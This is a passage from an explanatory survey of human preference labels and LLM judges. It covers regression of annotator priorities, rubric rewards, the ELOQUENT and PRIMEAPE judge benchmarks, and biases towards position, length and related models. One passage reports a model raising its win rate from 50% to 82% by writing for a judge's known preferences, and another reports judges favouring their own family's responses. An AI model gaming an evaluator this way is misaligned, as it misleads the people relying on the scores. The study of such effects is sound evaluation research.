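The overall verdict is often redundant once the specific verdicts are known. Pan and colleagues found that when the criteria favoured one response, annotators almost never contradicted their own scores in the overall verdict. It adds most when the criteria conflict, because it shows which criterion the annotator put first, and when they all tie, because it can reflect a quality that isn't on the list.

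A collection like PRIMEAPE provides fairly little evidence about trade-offs because its criteria rarely conflict. A team could learn more about its annotators' priorities by collecting more pairs in which the criteria conflict than by collecting more overall verdicts on easy pairs.

Researchers can estimate the priorities with a regression that predicts the overall choice from the differences between the responses. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, did this for 5,240 pairs from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties and longer conversations. GPT-4-Turbo rated the responses on 29 qualities, from friendliness to serious errors. For each quality, the researchers recorded +1 if A was better, −1 if B was better and 0 if they were equal, and fitted this formula:

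P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

Here φ (phi) is the recorded difference on a quality and α (alpha) is its weight. If A is better on one quality and the responses are equal on the rest, A's chance of winning is σ(α). A result of 50% means that the quality makes no difference. Li and colleagues fitted separate weights for each kind of request, and the formula predicted about 80% of choices correctly. These are the average chances of winning for a response with fewer errors:

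| Who chose | Fewer minor errors | Fewer moderate errors | Fewer severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.1% | 58.0% | 76.2% |
| Highest of 31 other models | 50.5% | 55.7% | 65.3% |

People cared about severe errors but hardly at all about smaller ones. For advice, they most valued rich information, length and good formatting. For creative writing, they valued novelty. When they had expressed an opinion, they most wanted the response to support it. They disliked responses that admitted a model's limits. On unsafe requests, harmlessness was among the three qualities they valued least, as might be expected when people vote on responses to their own requests. A reward model trained on such votes would learn what users want but very little about the people a response might harm.

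The weights for errors need caution because GPT-4-Turbo identified the errors itself. It is therefore likely to look more sensitive to them than people, who may not have noticed them or may have disagreed that they were errors. The researchers accepted 85.1% of the errors it reported. Still, the human results fit the experiments by Wu and Aji and by Hosking and colleagues, in which people overlooked false claims in well-written responses.

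Someone who knows the weights can exploit them. Li and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to aim for the three qualities that GPT-3.5-Turbo valued most in each kind of request. Its win rate with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge rose from 50% to 82%. Two of the researchers also judged responses to 80 instructions. Aiming for the qualities people valued most didn't change the win rate, but aiming for those they valued least lowered it to 35%.

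A fixed list of qualities can omit one that influenced the preferences. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) used a language model to look for concepts that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. Their regression estimates a general effect for each concept and a separate adjustment for each domain. Detail, for example, could make a response more likely to be preferred in every domain, but have a larger effect in some than in others. They applied this method to twelve sources of preferences, including people, LLM judges and reward models, across eight domains. As in the earlier study, judges consistently preferred responses written to match the qualities they favoured.

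*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) extends the search to newer judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It leaves out instructions with an objectively correct answer, because correctness would decide most of those choices. That makes style easier to study, but the resulting weights can't show how a judge trades off style against truth.

### Criteria written for each request

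A newer approach, often called rubrics as rewards, replaces fixed criteria with a checklist written for each instruction. A language model usually checks the response against each item, and the reward is the share of the available points that it earns:

reward = sum of the weights of the items met / sum of all the weights

For the mould question, a rubric might give 5 points for naming something that kills mould, 3 for telling the user to ventilate the room and 2 for saying how long to leave the cleaner on. A earns 3 points out of 10 and B earns 7, so B wins. If ventilation were worth 8 points, A would win by 8 to 7. Rubrics still require a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but a person or, often, a model now has to make it separately for every instruction.

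The advantage is that a rubric can be tailored to what a particular user needs. A general rubric in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) scores explanatory depth up to 4.0 and gives a response with minimal explanation less than 2. A model that applied this scale strictly would penalise the one-sentence answer about Canberra for being short, although the user asked only for a name. A rubric written for that question could give full marks for the name alone.

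Whether detailed criteria produce better training data is less clear. In He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B score responses in several ways, built preference pairs from the scores, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set. The results are averages over five benchmarks:

| How the model scored responses | Result after training |
|---|---|
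| No preference training | 34.03 |
| One response at a time, with no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Two at a time, with no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Two at a time, with general guidelines and explanations | 41.23 |
| Two at a time, with task-specific guidelines and explanations | 40.33 |

The simplest method did best, and He and colleagues suggest that detailed checklists restrict the judge too much. But most of the gap between the first and last methods appeared when the model had to score two responses at once. Replacing general guidelines with task-specific ones lowered the result by only 0.9 points. A language model had written those guidelines, and a newer one might write or follow them better.

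The source of the criteria may matter more than their number. Calderon and colleagues found that LLM judges predicted human preferences better when given concepts that explained earlier human choices. Wang and colleagues trained judges on checklists drawn from human justifications, and the judges improved on difficult comparisons. Both results suggest taking criteria from what people have noticed in real responses, not only from a model's predictions of what they care about.

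None of these experiments directly compares request-specific rubrics with human verdicts on fixed criteria. A fair comparison would train the same model twice on the same response pairs, once with rubric scores and once with merged human verdicts, and then have new annotators judge the results. It should also report the compute a model uses to check every rubric item and the time annotators spend on their verdicts.

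## How well language models reproduce the labels

LLM judges cost far less than human annotators, but they are only useful if they usually pick what a person would have picked. Researchers have tested this twice on the five-criterion labels, in ELOQUENT Lab's 2025 competition and in PRIMEAPE itself. By plain accuracy, the best system in each test did worse than always giving the most common label, or only slightly better.

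### The 2025 competition

Teams received 99 labelled English pairs for development and then predicted the labels of a much larger hidden test set. For each criterion, a system answered A, B, "both good" or "both bad", so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In their 2025 overview, Mikhailov and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

| Criterion | VerbaNexAI (winner) | FHS (late, unranked) | UTK | Organisers' baseline |
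|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 45.91 | 51.12 | 39.98 | 33.81 |
| Naturalness | 30.29 | 44.39 | 33.01 | 29.17 |
| Truthfulness | 75.16 | 80.53 | 38.62 | 17.95 |
| Safety | 94.15 | 83.33 | 48.96 | 17.95 |
| Overall quality | 39.42 | 10.10 | 33.01 | 49.60 |
| Average | 56.99 | 53.89 | 38.72 | 29.70 |

The winning system used a language model with only 1 billion parameters. For each new pair, it looked up the most similar labelled pairs, shortened them with a summarising model and put them in the prompt as examples. Almanza-Gonzalez, Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Prediction of Human Preferences and Explanation Generation with LLM* and take its score of 94.15% on safety as evidence of a remarkable ability to identify human preferences.

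A program that always gave the most common label for each criterion, without reading the responses, would average about 71.7% on the development pairs, well above the winner's 56.99%. Andresen and colleagues, who entered as FHS, counted the labels in those pairs. On safety, 97.0% were "both good". The most common label covered 85.9% of the pairs on truthfulness, 67.7% on relevance, 56.6% on overall quality and 51.5% on naturalness.

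That comparison is rough, because the development split has only 99 pairs and isn't the test set. PRIMEAPE's English pairs, which come from the same annotation work, give a better estimate. Always giving the most common label averages 65.4% on those pairs, although merging the two kinds of tie makes the labels a little easier to guess.

The other entries' accuracy also depended heavily on how many ties they predicted. The organisers' baseline, a prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had the best accuracy on overall quality, where annotators usually picked a winner, and the worst on truthfulness and safety, where most labels were ties. Andresen and colleagues suspect that it nearly always answered A or B. Their own entry may instead have mostly answered "both good". Its test scores on every criterion except safety are within about five points of the tie rates in the English labels. This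 would explain why it got only 10.10% on overall quality.

Almanza-Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a 70-billion-parameter model on development data. It reached 73.3% with four similar examples in the prompt and 67.3% with four random ones. The better result is barely above the 71.7% that constant answers would score on the full development split.

### A measure that constant answers can't win

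Accuracy rewards a system for giving the commonest label. Macro-F1 reduces this problem by scoring each label separately and averaging the results. For one label, the score is:

F1 = 2 × correct uses / (judge's uses + annotators' uses)

Suppose annotators compared 100 pairs on truthfulness and recorded 80 ties, 10 wins for A and 10 for B. Judge 1 labels every pair a tie. Judge 2 matches the annotators on eight of the ten wins for each side and labels the other four pairs ties. It also labels 20 of the annotators' 80 ties as wins, ten for A and ten for B.

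| Label | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 2 × 80 / (100 + 80) = 0.89 | 2 × 60 / (64 + 80) = 0.83 |
| A | 0 | 2 × 8 / (18 + 10) = 0.57 |
| B | 0 | 2 × 8 / (18 + 10) = 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Judge 1 has higher accuracy than Judge 2 (80% against 76%), but only Judge 2 can distinguish a more truthful response from a less truthful one, and its macro-F1 is much higher.

The disadvantage of macro-F1 is that a very rare label counts as much as a common one. French annotators picked a winner on safety in only one of 103 pairs, so a judge's macro-F1 for French safety can change considerably depending on how it labels that pair.

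### Twelve judges on PRIMEAPE

For PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues gave each judge the instruction, the two responses and short definitions of the criteria, and asked for A, B or a tie on all five. The judges saw no labelled examples. These are some of the results, averaged over the seven languages. Every row except the last shows macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini | Commonest label |
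|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 58.5 | 51.7 | 52.2 | 50.9 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 24.2 | 23.0 |
| Naturalness | 40.2 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Truthfulness | 53.2 | 49.1 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 43.8 | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.4 |
| Safety | 46.1 | 45.3 | 40.0 | 38.6 | 40.4 | 18.6 | 15.8 | 39.4 |
| Overall quality | 49.1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 47.7 | 48.1 | 26.9 | 22.9 |
| Average | 49.4 | 46.8 | 46.5 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 34.8 | 21.5 | 28.3 |
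| Accuracy | 68.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 62.3% | 61.0% | 46.6% | 25.7% | 66.0% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than a baseline that always predicts the most common label. The baseline has an advantage the judges lack, because it takes the label frequencies from the data it predicts. Nine of the twelve judges had a higher macro-F1 than the baseline, so most of them can tell the three labels apart to some extent.

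The results by criterion matter more than the averages. GPT-4o-mini scored within three points of the best judge on overall quality, but its safety score was less than half the best judge's. A team that tested it only on overall quality might reasonably adopt it, then get very poor safety labels.

Naturalness was the hardest criterion for the strongest judges. One likely reason is that the annotators looked for stock phrases that the judges' prompts didn't mention.

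On safety, only four judge models scored above 39.4, the score they would get by always answering "tie". The others picked a winner far too often. In Yoruba, 92.5% of the annotators' safety verdicts were ties, but GPT-4o-mini and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models almost always picked a winner, and their accuracy was 6%.

The number of ties may also explain why the judges agreed with people most in Hindi, where the median judge scored 56.2, compared with 35.4 to 44.5 in the other languages. Hindi annotators almost always picked a winner on relevance, naturalness and overall quality, as the judges tend to do. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the judges understand Hindi responses better than responses in the other languages.

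Mikhailov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program couldn't find a verdict in it, so some errors were due to missing or unreadable verdicts rather than poor judgement. In Yoruba, Phi-4-mini gave a readable verdict only 1.9% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only 12.9%.

The wording of the prompt also affected which judge came first. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt on each of the 35 combinations of language and criterion, and the same judge came first under all three in only four combinations. Closely matched judges are therefore best compared under several prompts.

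### Why a vote among judges didn't help

If judges make different mistakes, a majority vote should correct many of them. The five strongest judges were each wrong about 38% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong on the same verdict less than 1% of the time (0.38⁵ = 0.008).

Mikhailov and colleagues found that all five judges gave the same wrong verdict 8.9% of the time. When one judge was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time. The five also agreed with each other more than with the annotators (average kappa of 0.46 against 0.28). Judges from the same company agreed hardly more than judges from different ones (0.30 against 0.29), so choosing models from several developers doesn't solve the problem of shared errors.

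A vote among the five judges had a macro-F1 of 48.9 and an accuracy of 68.2%, better than most of the individual judges but slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Adding weaker judges lowered the macro-F1 to 46.5 with nine judges and 45.7 with all twelve.

In 57% of the unanimous errors, the judges preferred one response where the annotator had called a tie. The judges may pick a winner too often, or they may have detected a real difference that the annotator considered too small to count. An "error" here is only a disagreement with one person's label, and the Canberra pair shows that such labels can be mistaken. The unanimous errors would be a sensible place to look for more mistaken labels, and a second human opinion on all of the roughly 1,000 cases would cost about $1,000.

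### One question at a time, with and without reasons

Since one criterion can influence the verdict on another, it might seem better to ask a judge about each in a separate request. Mikhailov and colleagues tested this, both with and without a written reason before each verdict. The average macro-F1 scores were:

| Request | Verdicts only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| All five criteria together | 38.3 | 39.6 |
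| One criterion at a time | 38.1 | 36.6 |

Judging each criterion in a separate request lowered the score by just 0.2 points when the judge gave only verdicts. When the judge also had to give reasons, separate requests lowered the score by 3.0 points, and every judge did worse. Separate requests also require five calls per pair instead of one.

Reasons improved the average slightly when all five criteria were in one request, mainly because the three weakest judges then produced more readable verdicts. Six of the other nine judges did worse. Among the seven judges that reliably gave readable verdicts, the average gain was zero.

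When each criterion was judged in a separate request, asking for reasons lowered macro-F1 most on truthfulness, by 4.6 points. It had almost no effect on naturalness and overall quality. Perhaps a judge that must write about truthfulness alone is more likely to find a small difference and pick a winner where the annotator would have called a tie. The reasons were also about twice as long in separate requests, averaging 65 words against 33. Mikhailov and colleagues didn't test what caused the drop.

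The comparison is slightly biased towards the joint request, because the researchers chose each language's prompt by how well it worked with all five criteria together. It also measures agreement with annotators who answered all five questions in one sitting. If a halo effect influenced their answers, a judge that kept the criteria perfectly separate would agree with them less. The result is a good argument against paying for separate requests to match these labels, but it doesn't show that joint requests keep the criteria more distinct.

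### Clear reasons for wrong verdicts

A judge's written justification might help readers spot an unreliable verdict, for example when the justification is muddled or supports the other response. To test this, Mikhailov and colleagues gave members of the research team 390 judge-written justifications in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the instruction or the responses. The readers had to work out which verdict each justification supported.

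When the judge's verdict differed from the annotator's, readers inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the justifications and the annotator's from 2%. Most of the rest were too unclear to infer either verdict. When the judge's verdict was correct, readers inferred it from 85% of the justifications. Justifications for wrong verdicts were therefore about as clear as those for correct ones.

The 2% is low largely because a text that clearly supports A can't also support B. The 87% is more informative because it means a wrong verdict usually comes with an explanation that fits it.

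A model's explanation for disagreeing with an annotator can be reasonable. In one published pair, the responses list unique selling points for an online survey tool. The annotator preferred A overall because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred B because it focused on features that set the tool apart from competitors, whereas A included benefits of online software in general. The benchmark counts Gemini's verdict as wrong, although Gemini's argument is arguably better than the annotator's, because a selling point that every competitor shares isn't unique.

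The researchers also used a language model to estimate how much of each human justification followed from the judge's, to test whether judges give the same reasons as people. The score was 36 to 39 out of 100 when the judge's verdict was correct and 21 to 23 when it was wrong. So the reasons for correct and wrong verdicts differ in content, though not in clarity. The researchers did not check these estimates against human judgement, and users can't make them without a human justification for comparison.

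The 2025 competition gave a similarly weak result for explanations. Mikhailov and colleagues report that GPT-4o rated only 33.04% of the winning system's explanations as matching the annotators' reasoning. The MetaJudge experiment showed that a judge can also reach the right verdict while missing the faults that people noticed. Checking a sample of verdicts against human ones is therefore still necessary, even when the explanations are convincing.

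### Bias towards position, length and related models

Mikhailov and colleagues also measured three known biases separately for each criterion.

Position bias was measured by having each judge compare every pair in both orders. A verdict for the response shown first counted as +1, a verdict for the second as −1 and a tie as 0, so a judge with no position bias should average 0.

The test for length bias was how often judges and annotators preferred the longer response, counting a tie as half. On average, judges preferred it 64.9% of the time and annotators 60.2%.

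Self-preference was measured as how much more a judge favoured responses from its own model or model family than the annotators did, minus the same figure for six unrelated judges. The subtraction keeps a response that all judges overrate from counting as favouritism.

| Criterion | Position score | Extra preference for the longer response, in points | Self-preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
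| Relevance | +0.20 | +1.4 | +4.1 |
| Naturalness | +0.06 | +6.5 | +5.3 |
| Truthfulness | +0.14 | +6.2 | +4.4 |
| Safety | +0.17 | +6.2 | +1.7 |
| Overall quality | +0.12 | +3.2 | +5.7 |

The weakest judges had the strongest position bias. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the first response in both orders in 45.7% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost no average bias and kept the same verdict in about 87% of cases when the order was reversed. Qwen3-32B changed its verdict in nearly a third of cases, but its average bias was also close to zero because its switches towards the first and second positions cancelled out.

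Position bias could have raised some judges' scores. Annotators chose response A more often than B on every criterion except safety, so a judge that favoured the first response would agree with them slightly more often. When the researchers reversed the order, the average macro-F1 fell from 38.3 to 37.5, which is consistent with this. Judging every pair in both orders and accepting only verdicts that stay the same would remove the advantage, but it would require twice as many judgements.

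Length bias was largest where the lengths differed most. On overall quality, judges and annotators chose the longer response about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than annotators did. Longer responses usually contain more information, so some of this gap may reflect a difference in taste rather than a reaction to length alone. When the annotator called a tie and the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. A model trained on these verdicts would probably learn to write more than people want.

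Judges showed self-preference in nine of the twelve pairings with a related model. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's responses by 11.0 points, and GPT-4o-mini favoured its own by 10.0. But GPT-4o-mini disfavoured GPT-4's responses by 7.0 points, and Llama 3.3 slightly disfavoured its own. A shared developer is therefore a reason to test for bias but doesn't prove that it exists. Self-preference was smallest on safety, possibly because so few of these responses differed in harmfulness.

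### Judging safety on riskier requests

PRIMEAPE barely tests safety judges, because it uses everyday instructions and bans refusals. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of harder requests. One had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The other had 56 requests involving violence, crime or similar harm. GPT-4o-mini responded to them all, and six judges from at least five companies answered six yes-or-no questions about each response.

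The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two judges. These are the results in English:

| Question about the response | Advice and decisions: same answer | Alpha | Violence and crime: same answer | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
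| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Does it include warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

On helpfulness, the judges gave the same answer about 90% of the time in both sets, but alpha was 0.19 in the first and 0.78 in the second. Nearly every response in the first set got the same label, so most of the agreement could have come from chance. The labels varied more in the second set, so chance would account for less of the agreement there.

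The judges agreed no better than chance on whether advice was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly accepted it. The judges were applying different meanings of "safe", and a vote would hide that difference. Their high agreement on violent requests is less impressive because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests, and refusals are easy to recognise.

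Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the responses into five languages to test whether a judge would label them the same way. One response predicted a person's credit score without a disclaimer. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the English version safe but the Hindi translation unsafe, giving the missing warning as the reason, although the English version had no warning either. In the examples they read, this judge was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out.

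They ran a similar test with ten rewritten versions of each piece of advice, and alpha for a single judge's safety verdicts ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Some of the variation in the verdicts is justified, because some versions were deliberately more enthusiastic and others more cautious. A judge could reasonably consider a cautious assessment of a loan applicant safer than a confident one.

The study has no human labels, so it can measure how consistent the judges are but not how accurate. A judge that called everything safe would be perfectly consistent. GPT-4o-mini came close to this, giving every piece of advice the same safety label in all six languages. It had also written the responses, so self-preference may have influenced its labels.

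### What the scores can't settle

Each pair has only one human label, so nobody knows how often a second trained annotator would choose the same one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.8% would be close to the best possible result if people would agree with each other only 70% of the time, but a model could do much better if they would agree 90% of the time. MultiPref's experts often disagreed, so 70% is plausible for overall quality, but probably not for safety, where most labels are ties.

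The twelve judges are older than today's strongest models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, date from 2025. Mikhailov and colleagues used the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to help refine the program that extracted the verdicts, but did not test that model as a judge. Each judge answered each request only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Newer judges will probably do better on tasks that depend on ability, such as checking facts, following the answer format and ignoring the order of the responses. The strongest of the twelve already had little trouble with format or order. But even a very capable model can't infer how readily a particular team of annotators calls a tie without a clear rule for ties or some labelled examples, and PRIMEAPE's judges had neither.
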